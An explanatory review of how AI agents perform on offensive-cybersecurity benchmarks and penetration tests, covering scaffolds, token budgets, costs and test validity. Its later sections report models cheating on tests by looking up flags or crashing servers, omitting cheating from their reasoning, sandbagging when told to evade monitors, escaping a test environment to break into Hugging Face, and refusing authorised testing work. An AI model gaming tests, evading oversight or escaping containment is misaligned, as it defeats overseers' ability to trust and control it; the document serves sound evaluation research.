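An agent can lose a lot of time finding and installing programs it needs. *Systematic Capability Benchmarking of Frontier Large Language Models for Offensive Cyber Tasks* (April 2026) tested ten models on all 200 tasks of NYU CTF Bench and compared an ordinary Linux machine with one that had more than 100 security programs ready to use. The better-equipped machine raised the share of solved tasks by 9.5 percentage points, probably in part by saving the agent that work.

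Several other ideas did not help. Automatically written prompts and tips for each category of task often lowered scores on the better-equipped machine. The scaffold, D-CIPHER, has a planner that decides what to do and executors that do it. Using different models for the two roles did not meaningfully help, and pairing a stronger model with a weaker one did worse than using a single model for both.

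The choice of model mattered more than any of this. Claude 4.5 Opus solved 59% of the tasks. The original D-CIPHER had solved 19.0% of the same tasks, according to *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026). The extra programs can explain perhaps a quarter of that 40-point difference, and most of the rest probably came from better models. Some of the difference may have come from memorization, because the tasks and many of their solutions had been public for years.

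It is hard to say which scaffold is best. The survey compares D-CIPHER's 19.0% with EnIGMA's 13.5% and credits the difference to how D-CIPHER divides its work. But *CTFusion* (2026) tested both scaffolds with the same three models, and EnIGMA did better with every one. The original scores came from separate publications, so more than the scaffold may have differed. A design that helps one model keep track of a task may also hinder another.

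A scaffold made for security doesn't always outperform a general one. In *CREBench* (2026), agents had to work out how compiled programs encrypt data. Codex, OpenAI's commercial coding agent, recovered 52.1% of the flags, compared with 39.6% for the benchmark's own scaffold and 33.3% for D-CIPHER, a scaffold designed for capture the flag.

### A built-in procedure for testing websites

Dahiya and colleagues, who also ran the test on 150 functions, found a much larger effect when they gave agents a procedure to follow. They built five web applications with 118 known flaws and tried four approaches. In the first, a general model received only the website's address and an instruction to test it. In the second, it also had a web browser and a professional web-testing program. The third added a separate procedure for each family of flaws, which told the agent what to check, kept track of the accounts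 it was using, and required it to compare results before reporting a flaw. The fourth dropped the extra tools and used fixed program checks for the final confirmation.

Their summary says that general models found 4–8% of the known flaws with prompting alone and 10–19% with the tools, while the procedure raised detection above 50% per family of flaws. The detailed results for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, add up to higher totals:

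| Approach | Known flaws found by Claude Code |
|---|---|
| Prompting alone | 17 of 118 (14%) |
| With external tools | 36 of 118 (31%) |
| With tools and a procedure | 83 of 118 (70%) |
| With a procedure and fixed checks | 68 of 118 (58%) |

The two sets of figures differ, but both rank the approaches in the same order, and in both the procedure improves results more than the tools do. Testers who try things at random miss flaws they would have found with a checklist, and this seems as true of models as of people.

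Results still depended on the model. With the same procedure and tools, Gemini 3.1 Pro found 48 flaws, compared with Claude Code's 83, and made 45 false reports. In longer runs, it lost track of the procedure and began testing pages at random. GPT-5.4 couldn't complete the procedure because it repeatedly refused to continue, citing cybersecurity risk.

The approach with fixed checks found 15 fewer flaws than the third approach, but it took 15–17 minutes and cost $3–5 per website, compared with 30–60 minutes and $15–30 for the approaches that relied on general models throughout. For a company that tests its websites every week, the cheaper version might well be the better choice.

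The procedures may help less on other applications. The same team built the applications, listed their flaws and wrote the procedures, so the procedures may fit these flaws unusually well. An application with a flaw outside the listed families would be a harder test, because a checklist can also make an agent less likely to look for anything that isn't on it.

### Larger token budgets

Letting a model work for longer requires less skill than any other method. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two cyber ranges, The Last Ones and an industrial one. Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, and AISI saw no sign of the gains levelling off.

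Each further gain of the same size takes more tokens, however. AISI found that performance rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling adds about the same amount. Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 9.8 of the 32 steps with 10 million tokens. A 59% improvement from using ten times as many tokens would add about 5.8 steps, or about 1.7 per doubling. Going from 10 million to 20 million tokens would therefore add about 1.7 steps, as would going from 50 million to 100 million.

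A larger budget also can't make up for a weak model. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o, from 2024, completed only 1.7 steps. Even with the same 59% gain from a tenfold larger budget, it would complete fewer than three. AISI reports that newer models benefit disproportionately from larger budgets, probably because they are better at noticing mistakes and less likely to use the extra tokens repeating them.

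AISI acknowledges that its limit of 2.5 million tokens on short tasks and its simple scaffold lead it to underestimate what the models can do. It keeps the limit to compare new models with old ones, and because the best models would otherwise succeed too often to measure. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time within the limit, and the sixth every time without it. A low limit is reasonable for measuring a trend, but results with large token budgets are a better guide to what a well-funded attacker could do.

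### Specialised or general models

Dahiya and colleagues argue that security needs purpose-built models. They point out that specialised models have done well in programming and finance, that general models refuse legitimate work, and that their own model raised fewer false alarms than general models in the test on functions. Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning's results on naming vulnerabilities also support their argument.

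The opposing argument is that the largest gains of 2026 came from general models getting better at programming and long tasks. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* attributes earlier failures largely to general weaknesses in basic logic, programming and depth of reasoning. If that is right, removing those weaknesses should improve security work even without special training. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of security tasks the best models could complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time an expert would need, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Figures from the research organisation METR imply a doubling every 4.2 months for software tasks in general. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did considerably better than the security trend predicted.

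RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes research in which both novices and people with technical backgrounds found the harder contest tasks very difficult, even with eight hours and the best chatbots of August 2025. RAND now reports that people without security expertise can solve all of those tasks using general coding agents such as Claude Code. Both the models and the scaffolds had changed in the meantime, but neither was made specifically for security.

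These arguments rest on rather different comparisons:

| Evidence | What it compares | What else differed | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test on 150 functions | One specialised model with six general ones | Size, reasoning settings, caution when unsure | The specialised model's developers |
| Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning | An 8-billion-parameter specialised model with general models of that size and larger | Starting model, training in reasoning | Its developers |
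| RedSage | A specialised model with its general relatives and GPT-5 | Size, instruction tuning | Its developers |
| Web applications | One general model with and without a procedure | Tools | The procedure's developers |
| AISI's tests | Newer general models with older ones | Every aspect of the models' training | A government institute |

The web-application experiment is good evidence for giving a model a specialised procedure, but it is weaker evidence for specialised models than Dahiya and colleagues suggest. Its best result came from Claude Code, which is general-purpose, and the researchers say only that their own attack model found a comparable share of the flaws. AISI's results show that general models improved quickly, but no specialised model was tested, so the results can't show that one of similar size would have done worse. The companies behind the leading models also don't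 publish everything they train them on, so a "general" model may have had a great deal of security training.

Specialised models are themselves built on general ones. Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning began as Llama, RedSage as Qwen3, and Dahiya and colleagues' models as an open model with 80 billion parameters. The disagreement is therefore about how much security training adds to a general model, and whether that gain lasts once a better general model comes out.

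To find out what the training adds, a fair comparison would use the same starting model with and without it. It would also hold the reasoning setting, tools, documents, token budget and number of attempts fixed, and somebody with no stake in the result would run it. KaliBench comes fairly close, although some of RedSage's developers ran it:

| Share of commands exactly right | No help | With manuals |
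|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 18.3% | 73.1% |
| RedSage, built on Qwen3-8B's base version | 19.7% | 67.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 20.9% | 80.9% |

Security training helped slightly when the model had to rely on memory, and hurt when it could read the manuals. Turning on Qwen3's reasoning helped more in both cases. These results cover only one kind of task, and the training may have been more useful on others, such as naming vulnerabilities. But they suggest that a security team should try giving a good general model the right documents before paying to train its own.

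The strongest commercial models also did best at writing commands from memory. GPT-5.6 Sol got 61.7% right, compared with 41.3% for the best open model. Claude Opus 5 answered only 73.5% of the requests and got 59.9% of those right, so its score on the whole test was 44.0%. Even a capable model is no use for requests it refuses, and this is the best practical argument for specialised models. Another argument is that an organisation can run a small model on its own computers and keep confidential data there, but this is true of small open models in general. Qwen3-8B, for example, runs on the same hardware as RedSage.

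A buyer choosing between a small specialised model and a large general one should test both on the same budget, including the cost of checking their reports, and give each the tools and documents it would have in actual use. Giving both the same number of tokens would ignore the specialised model's main advantage, which is that it costs less per token. A specialised model that does worse with equal tokens could still do better on an equal budget.

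A score depends on the whole system, not only on the model. Claude Code, for example, found 17 flaws in one set-up and 83 in another. To measure the contribution of one part, *Reveree* (2026), a study of agents that analyse compiled programs, keeps the scaffold, tools and environment fixed and varies only the model and the prompt. Even then, the result may change with another scaffold, as it did for EnIGMA and D-CIPHER.

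The gains from different changes can't be added together. Tips for contest tasks often became useless or harmful once the agent had better tools, and RedSage's training was an advantage only when the manuals weren't provided. Anyone who replaces one part of a working system, even with one that scores better elsewhere, therefore has to retest the whole system.

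## Comparison with professionals in findings, time and cost

Most test scores are hard to interpret on their own. GPT-6 Astra solved 38% of Irregular's FrontierCyber challenges, but it is hard to say whether that is professional work without knowing how many a human expert would solve. The CyberMetric volunteers provided a human baseline for knowledge questions. For practical work, researchers have compared what people and agents find when they do the same job, measured how long experts need for tasks that a model can complete, and compared what people and agents cost.

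### Ten professionals on a university network

The fullest side-by-side comparison comes from Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*. They had ten hired professionals and several AI agents test the same live university network, which had about 8,000 machines. It was Stanford's computer science network, according to Gray Swan's *Conducting The First Live Enterprise Comparison Between Agents and Human Professionals*. Each professional received $2,000, a student-level account and a computer with testing software, and agreed to work for about ten hours.

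Lin and colleagues also built their own agent, ARTEMIS. A supervising model divides the job among helper agents, and another component tries to reproduce each finding before reporting it. One version used OpenAI's GPT-5 throughout. The other, "mixed" version switched between five supervising models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and used Claude Sonnet 4 for the helpers. Both ran for 16 hours, but only the first ten hours counted.

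The researchers scored each valid finding by adding three numbers:

score = difficulty of detection + difficulty of exploitation + severity weight

Both difficulties run from 1 to 10, and the severity weight runs from 1 for an informational finding to 8 for a critical one. If a tester confirmed a vulnerability without exploiting it, the researchers subtracted a fifth of the exploitation difficulty instead of adding all of it. A critical vulnerability rated 3 for both difficulties was therefore worth 14 points if exploited and 10.4 if only confirmed.

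| Place | Tester | Reports | Valid | Difficulty | Severity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best professional | 13 | 13 | 67.4 | 44 | 111.4 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS, mixed | 11 | 9 | 41.2 | 54 | 95.2 |
| 3 | Second professional | 8 | 8 | 45.0 | 45 | 90.0 |
| 4 | Third professional | 13 | 13 | 21.8 | 64 | 85.8 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 6 | 24.2 | 29 | 53.2 |
| 11 | Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 4 | 12.6 | 26 | 38.6 |
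| 13 | Lowest professional | 3 | 3 | 12.4 | 13 | 25.4 |
| 14 | CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 4 | 10.6 | 13 | 23.6 |
| 15 | CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 4 | 7.4 | 12 | 19.4 |

Three other agents found nothing. Claude Code and MAPTA refused the task, and Incalmo got stuck while exploring the network. Codex stopped after less than 20 minutes and CyAgent after just under two hours, while people kept submitting findings throughout the time they had.

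The mixed version of ARTEMIS came second on severity and third on difficulty, so its high place doesn't depend much on how the scoring balances the two. However, the scoring didn't penalize false reports, and ARTEMIS would have fallen to third if the researchers had deducted three points for each one. The ranking is also based on a single run of each version, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their samples were too small for meaningful statistical tests.

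### Nine of ten people, or 9 findings against 49

Euronews (2025) correctly reported that the agent outperformed nine of the ten human testers. The agent made nine valid findings, and the ten testers combined made 49, counting each vulnerability once. Comparing the agent with this combined total can make it look far behind.

The ten professionals each made between 3 and 13 valid findings, with an average of 6.9. Together they made 69, or 49 after removing duplicates. Eight of them made fewer findings than the mixed version, which made nine. A client would have to hire the whole group for roughly 100 hours of work to get all 49, whereas the agent worked for ten hours. Most of the vulnerabilities were each found by only one or two people, so each extra tester added a good deal. Ten runs of ARTEMIS would probably also find more than nine, but nobody knows how much the runs would overlap.

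Aggarwal and Singh, two executives of the security company HackerOne, emphasise in *Stanford's Test Proves the Point* that the best human scored 17% higher than the best agent, and 63% higher on technical difficulty. These figures are also correct, but they compare the agent with the best of ten people. That person had done significant work on the network's public side before the test began. HackerOne sells testing that combines AI with human experts, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion that companies need both.

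The mixed version of ARTEMIS came second, beating nine of the ten people, and cost $59 an hour, almost the same as the average American penetration tester's salary. The GPT-5 version cost $18 an hour, but it came seventh and beat five people. Lin and colleagues' summary mentions ARTEMIS's second place and a price of $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional, but that ranking and that price belong to different versions.

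### What ARTEMIS missed

ARTEMIS worked through text commands and had trouble with graphical interfaces. Eight of the ten professionals found a critical vulnerability that let them control a Windows machine through a web page. ARTEMIS found the same page but reported only minor problems with it and moved on. It tended to report each finding immediately, while the best professionals were more likely to use a finding to get further into the network.

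ARTEMIS's false reports partly had the same cause. Of the 22 reports from its two versions, 15 were valid, compared with 69 of the people's 71. In one false report, ARTEMIS tried a default password and took the website's reply as a successful login, when the site had only sent it back to the login page. Anyone looking at the screen would have seen this. Working through text did help once, when modern browsers refused to open an old server's page. The people gave up on the server, but both versions of ARTEMIS got in.

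Lin and colleagues then gave the GPT-5 version hints about four vulnerabilities it had missed. It found each of them with at least one level of hint, which suggests it had more trouble working out where to look than carrying out the attacks.

Some conditions favoured the agents. The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. A researcher watched each agent throughout in case it did something dangerous. Lin and colleagues say they designed a second version of their scaffold after studying how one of the strongest participants had worked, so ARTEMIS may have been partly fitted to this network. However, ordinary penetration tests last one or two weeks, and it is unclear whether people or agents would gain more from the extra time.

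The models are now well out of date. The newest, GPT-5, was released in August 2025 and solved 48.6% of Cybench's contest tasks with ARTEMIS. Six months later, Claude Opus 4.6 solved nearly all of them under a more generous rule, and by December 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra had succeeded in every run of AISI's tests on Zero Energy. Current models would very likely do better on the Stanford network, though tests on a simulated range can't measure how many false reports they would make there.

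The effect of the scaffold may last longer. On Cybench, a set of contest tasks, GPT-5 did about as well with CyAgent (45.9%) as with ARTEMIS. But over ten hours on a large live network, it scored 19.4 with CyAgent and 53.2 with ARTEMIS.

### How long the same task takes

Agents are usually much faster than people on the tasks they can do. *Open AI GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos on Cyber Hacking*, an article about an AISI test, describes a program-analysis puzzle that took an expert about 12 hours. GPT-5.5 solved it in under 11 minutes for $1.73. In RAND's research, Claude Code solved each contest task in less than an hour, for under $20 in total, whereas people had up to eight hours.

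Some human times can't be compared directly with models' times. *AIRTBench* (2025), which tests attacks on AI systems, reports that people took 41.6 hours on average on one easy challenge, while models took between 0.4 and 1.4 minutes. But the human average for another challenge is 2,439.9 hours, or more than 100 days without a break, which can hardly all be working time. The human times probably include sleep, other work and days when nobody worked on the problem, so dividing them by the models' times greatly exaggerates the models' advantage.

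Speed comparisons also leave out the tasks that a model fails. A time horizon includes them by asking how long a task can be, measured in human expert time, before the model's success rate falls to a chosen level. METR developed the method for software tasks. Researchers first time experts on each task or estimate how long they would need. They then run the model on all the tasks and fit an S-shaped "logistic" curve to the results:

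chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b* log₂ *t*))

Here *t* is the expert's time, *a* reflects how capable the model is, and *b* determines how quickly its success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the value of *t* at which the curve crosses 50%, which happens when log₂ *t* = *a*/*b*. The 80% horizon is always shorter. The odds of success are 1 to 1 at 50% and 4 to 1 at 80%. If each doubling of task length halves the odds, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, so a 50% horizon of an hour would mean an 80% horizon of 15 minutes.

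Using this method, AISI estimated an 80% horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. That means the model would succeed four times out of five on security tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, provided they resemble the tasks in AISI's suite. The horizon isn't how long the model works or, as *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) points out about METR's figures, how long it can work unattended.

### How fast the horizon has grown

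In November 2025 AISI estimated that the best models' horizon was doubling every eight months. Its February 2026 estimate was 4.7 months. A 16-minute horizon would grow to 45 minutes in a year at the slower rate and 94 minutes at the faster one. Leaving out any single model kept the February estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did better than both trends, but AISI couldn't tell whether they were an exception or the start of faster growth.

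AISI couldn't measure their horizons precisely either. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. When a model solves almost all of these, AISI can't tell where its success begins to fall. AISI had also timed people on only a little over a third of the tasks, with few timings for the six longest, and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. An error that made every task look twice as long would double every horizon but leave the doubling time unchanged. Errors that mainly affect the long tasks would distort the doubling time too.

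Without AISI's cap of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, the best models succeeded too often for it to calculate a horizon. Raising the token limit can therefore change a horizon considerably. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, made a separate estimate with ten security professionals. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus found a 50% horizon of about three hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex with two million tokens. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an online summary of the research, reports that GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when it was rerun with ten million tokens on the tasks it had failed. At Lyptus's doubling time of 5.7 months, that gain equals about ten months of progress, but some of it may have come from the second attempt rather than the extra tokens.

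Horizons from different studies are hard to combine. In June 2025, *extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) put the best models' 50% horizon at six minutes, doubling about every five months. At that rate, it would have reached about 18 minutes by February 2026, far below the three hours that Lyptus found for models from that month. The two studies roughly agree on the rate of growth, but they clearly measured task length differently. The trend within one study is therefore more trustworthy than a comparison of horizons between studies.

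Researchers have had trouble extending the estimates since May 2026 because the tasks are too easy for the best models. *The Customer Is the Builder* excludes models with a 50% horizon above 16 hours from its trend for software tasks. In June, Epoch AI instead combined about 15 security benchmarks into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. This supports AISI's finding of an acceleration, although the index and AISI's estimates use many of the same kinds of task.

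A statistical check from October gives a reason to be careful with the growth rates. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-examined METR's software results for 228 tasks and 26 models. The usual method assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for a model by the same amount. The paper found that this assumption held fairly well except for tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes, which were almost equally hard for models. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. If security tasks behave the same way, some of the rapid early growth reflected small improvements, and the more recent growth, at lengths of several hours, would be more impressive.

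### What a finding costs

The price of a successful run does not include the cost of failed runs. If each run costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, the average cost of one success is *c*/*p*, because it takes 1/*p* runs on average. *Cybersecurity AI* (2026) applies the same calculation to time. Written strategic guidance in its experiment raised an agent's success rate on a cyber range from 13.3% to 42.9%. The average run lengthened from about 17 minutes to 20, but the expected time per success fell from 126 minutes to 47.

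The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports AISI's costs for tasks that two models both solved reliably: about $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and 28 cents for the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro. Even if DeepSeek solved a harder task only once in 20 runs, at the same price per run, a success would cost $5.60. Running a model many times is practical if a program can recognise the one good result, as in a contest or on Zero Energy, where GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost per solution was $168. If a person has to check every result, checking the 19 failures may cost far more than the computing.

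For a penetration test, the full cost is closer to this:

cost per valid finding = [(running cost + watching cost) / share of runs that succeed + number of reports × checking cost] / number of valid findings

This example adds some assumptions to the Stanford results. Suppose one agent run in five fails, using its full ten hours and producing no reports. A person paid $60 an hour watches every run, as the researchers did, and checking each report takes two hours of someone's time at the same rate. The professionals also earn $60 an hour and work for ten hours without anyone watching.

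| | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | ARTEMIS, mixed | Average professional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten hours of work | $182 | $590 | $600 |
| Repeating failed runs | $46 | $148 | – |
| Watching all runs | $750 | $750 | – |
| Checking reports | $1,320 | $1,320 | $852 |
| Total | $2,298 | $2,808 | $1,452 |
| Valid findings | 6 | 9 | 6.9 |
| Cost per valid finding | $383 | $312 | $210 |

For the ten hours of work alone, the GPT-5 version costs about $30 per valid finding and a professional costs about $87. When all costs are included, the GPT-5 version costs more per valid finding than the professional. Five of its 11 reports were invalid or duplicates, and checking those five costs $600, more than three times the cost of the original run.

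These results depend on the assumptions. If nobody has to supervise the agent and checking a report takes less than about an hour, the GPT-5 version costs less per finding than a professional. The $60 covers only salary and leaves out the employer's other costs. At the $2,000 the participants were actually paid, a professional's finding would cost about $413, more than either agent's. Irregular found that successful runs cost substantially less with GPT-6 Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol at the same price per token. But the table suggests that fewer false reports and less supervision would save more than cheaper computing.

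This calculation counts all findings as equally valuable and leaves out the cost of what a tester misses. The valid findings from the mixed version of ARTEMIS were slightly more severe than the professionals', with a mean weight of 6.0 compared with 5.0. But neither version found the route to the Windows machine that eight of the ten professionals discovered, so a client relying on ARTEMIS alone would have left it open.

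## What a test score can and cannot show

Suppose a company reads that an agent solved 80% of a security benchmark and concludes that the agent could do some of its security work. The conclusion depends on four assumptions:

1. The agent earned its points in the way the test's makers intended.
2. Nothing about the test held the agent back.
3. The agent would do about as well on other tasks of the same kind.
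4. Those tasks are enough like the company's work.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. A test lacks it if agents can earn points by looking up the answers, or if the tasks have little to do with professional cybersecurity work.

### Answers in the training data

A test score can overstate a model's ability if the test questions or answers were in its training data, a problem called contamination. For example, a model that could solve 40% of the tasks unaided will score 52% if it has memorised the answers to a random fifth of them (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4).

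*Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 72 papers on language models and security from leading conferences of 2023 and 2024. Two reviewers checked each paper for nine common faults, and every paper had at least one. They judged that data leakage was present or likely in 47 papers (65.2%). Their definition covers both contamination and training on data that wouldn't normally be available in practice. In 27 of the 47 papers, leakage was only likely, for example because the test data had been online before the model's training ended. The 65.2% therefore partly reflects how hard it is to rule leakage out. Only ten of the 47 papers discussed leakage.

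To measure the effect, Evertz and colleagues trained models on some of the test data for a vulnerability-detection task. Leaking 20% of the test data raised the F1 score by about 0.08–0.11, and the gain grew almost in proportion to the amount leaked. An error of that size could easily reorder a ranking, but it couldn't make a model that fails nearly every task look like an expert. A model trained on the same data only once, among trillions of other words, would probably gain less.

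Readers often can't tell which version of a model a score belongs to. In 53 of the 72 papers, the researchers didn't describe their model precisely enough to identify the version. When Evertz and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment on hate speech detection with three versions of GPT-4, recall ranged from 41% to 82%. A buyer whose version differs from the one tested may get quite different results.

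The best protection against contamination is to use tasks whose solutions nobody has published. Testers can write private tasks or use material newer than the model's training data, but they have to replace the tasks once the solutions become public.

### Shortcuts during the test

An agent with tools can also find an answer while the test is running. Hamin and Edelman, of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), searched the centre's past test records and found that in at least 0.3% of the Cybench records, a model had succeeded by looking up flags or walkthroughs online. In at least 4.8% of the records from CAISI's own version of CVE-Bench, a test on known vulnerabilities, a model had crashed the server instead of exploiting the vulnerability, and the scoring program counted the crash as a success.

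Hamin and Edelman define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the testers implemented it. By this definition, a model can cheat without breaking any rule it was given. NIST, the standards agency that CAISI belongs to, explains that the validity of a measurement depends on the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model understood.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), a study from the security company Dreadnode, found much more cheating. The researchers ran 22 models on 23 medium-difficulty Cybench tasks with web search available. Each model attempted every task under three sets of instructions. One set didn't mention cheating, one asked the model to solve the challenge legitimately, and one warned that cheating would mean automatic failure. The researchers then audited every run for signs of cheating, such as searching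 for a published solution or looking for the flag on the agent's own machine.

| Instruction | Tasks with attempted cheating | Passed | Passed without cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.0% | 41.5% | 26.1% |
| Request | 18.6% | 42.2% | 36.0% |
| Warning | 8.5% | 36.6% | 34.4% |

With no instruction, 78 of the 210 passes involved cheating. Kouremetis and colleagues attribute the whole 15-point gap between the raw pass rate (41.5%) and the honest pass rate (26.1%) to cheating, but this probably overstates how much it inflated the models' apparent ability. When asked not to cheat, the models solved more tasks honestly, so they must have been looking up some answers they could have worked out. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 tasks with no instruction, eight of them honestly, and 20 when asked not to cheat, all honestly. The honest pass rates under the request and the warning suggest a true ability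 of about 35%, which would make the raw score six or seven points too high. Each model tried each task only once per instruction, so the figures for single models are rough.

Cheating also makes comparisons between models unfair, because some models do it far more often. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. These are not security tasks, so the rates may differ in security tests. But if two models can each solve 40 of 100 tasks honestly, and one cheats its way through 5% of the remaining 60 while the other cheats through 50%, they will score 43 and 70.

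Shortcuts might spread when several agents work together, as they do in many security scaffolds. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on general tasks with more than 20,000 agents. When the agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would count, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated too. Rejecting a cheat gave only limited protection, since 34% of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected one.

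### Finding the cheats

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) reports that every model the institute checked for cheating tried to cheat in some of its security tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* says that there were five models and that GPT-5.4's rate of attempted cheating was 14.1%. AISI staff read the transcripts before publishing a result, and as far as they know, no successful cheat has affected the institute's published scores.

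Asking a model about cheating can't replace reading the transcripts. When AISI asked models about their cheating, the models described it as wrong less than half the time, and they often hadn't mentioned it in their written reasoning. Cheating may become harder to detect, as OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning.

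Reading full transcripts takes too long when a run lasts many hours, and spot checks can miss rare events, so CAISI recommends using AI tools to help. These tools also need checking. Kouremetis and colleagues found that their AI judge overlooked evidence in transcripts of more than 100 messages. They added a program that searched for suspicious commands, and a person settled the remaining disagreements.

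Telling models not to cheat takes almost no effort and clearly helps, but eight of the 22 models still had at least one dishonest pass after the strictest warning. Testers therefore also need to prevent models from accessing the answers.

### Environments that were less closed than intended

Scores depend on whether the test environment is what the testers think it is. OpenAI (2026) described a case in August involving Irregular's contest tasks. Irregular had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake gave them access. In one task, the fictional target had the same name as a real website, and the model attacked the real one.

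Such a mistake can raise the agent's score if the agent finds a solution or a useful tool online, or lower it if the agent wastes effort on an unrelated system. Either way, the score isn't comparable with scores from a closed environment. The configuration mistake in Zero Energy caused a similar problem by giving the models access they should have had to gain themselves.

Mistakes can also make a task impossible. AISI found that it had misconfigured one security task so that no model could have solved it. A score of zero on that task would not show that a model was weak. Testers can have someone solve a task in the final environment before using it, and after the test they can check the network records to see what the agent connected to.

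Cutting off the internet prevents some of these errors but makes the test less realistic. In the other case that OpenAI described, AISI had deliberately left the connection on so that agents could download tools, as a real attacker would. Private tasks ease this trade-off because an agent can't look up a solution that nobody has put online, but the solutions must also be stored securely. InternetUA reports that in July a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts many AI benchmarks, while looking for the answers to a security test.

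### Scores that are too low

A refusal usually counts as a failure, even if the model could have done the task. Whether it should count depends on the purpose of the test. Someone who wants to know how dangerous a model could be has to consider people who get round its safeguards. AISI's *Incident Report* says that the institute tests models with some safety filters disabled for this reason. A company that will use the model with its normal safeguards should count refusals as failures, because the model won't do the tasks it refuses. Testers can meet both needs by reporting the overall score, the share of tasks refused, and the score on attempted tasks.

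A weak scaffold or a small token budget can also make the score too low. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports that in July 2026 AISI advised people to consider the computing budget whenever they interpret a result, and warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". Testers can check whether the budget is too small by running a sample of tasks at several budgets. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, it is a lower bound on what the model can do.

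Many of the models in older tests of code review could read only 512 tokens at a time, and Evertz and colleagues found that about 49% of vulnerable functions are longer than that. A model could therefore miss a flaw because it might never have received the faulty line.

A model could also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected. This isn't evidence that Astra does so unprompted, but it is another reason to treat a low score as weaker evidence than a high one. If the testers have ruled out cheating, a model that breaks into a system must have the ability to do so.

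### Luck and small samples

Even an honest score on a well-built test is partly luck. If a model answers 90% of the questions in CyberMetric-80 correctly, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 80) ≈ 0.066

or about seven percentage points either way. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions. On the full set of 10,000 questions, it would be only about 0.6 points.

This formula assumes that the questions are independent, which they often aren't. The 589 questions in ExCyTIn-Bench come from only eight simulated attacks, or about 74 per attack, and a model that misunderstands one attack will probably get several of its questions wrong. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the variance by

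1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

where *m* is the number of questions in each group and *ρ* is the correlation between answers in the same group. With a modest (invented) correlation of 0.05, the variance would be about 4.6 times as large, so the 589 questions would be worth about as much as 127 independent ones. The margin on a score of 60% would grow from about 4 points to 8.5.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on the Zero Energy network. By the usual 95% standard, that result is compatible with a true success rate as low as 74% (78% by a looser standard). More runs would make the estimate more precise, but only for Zero Energy. To learn how the model does on company networks in general, testers need to run it on more networks.

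The top score in a ranking tends to overstate that model's ability. If 20 models each had a 20% chance of solving each of 100 tasks, the highest scorer would typically solve about 27 by luck alone. A model chosen from the top of a ranking will therefore probably do somewhat worse on the next test.

Small samples are particularly misleading about false alarms. The test that Dahiya and colleagues ran included 72 harmless functions. Even if a model had flagged none of them, its actual false positive rate could still be about 4%, because a model with that rate would correctly clear all 72 about one time in 20. In a program where one function in a hundred is vulnerable, a model with that rate and 90% recall would have a precision of only about 18%. So even a perfect score on a test this size can't establish that a model is precise enough for a large program.

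### Tasks that differ from the job

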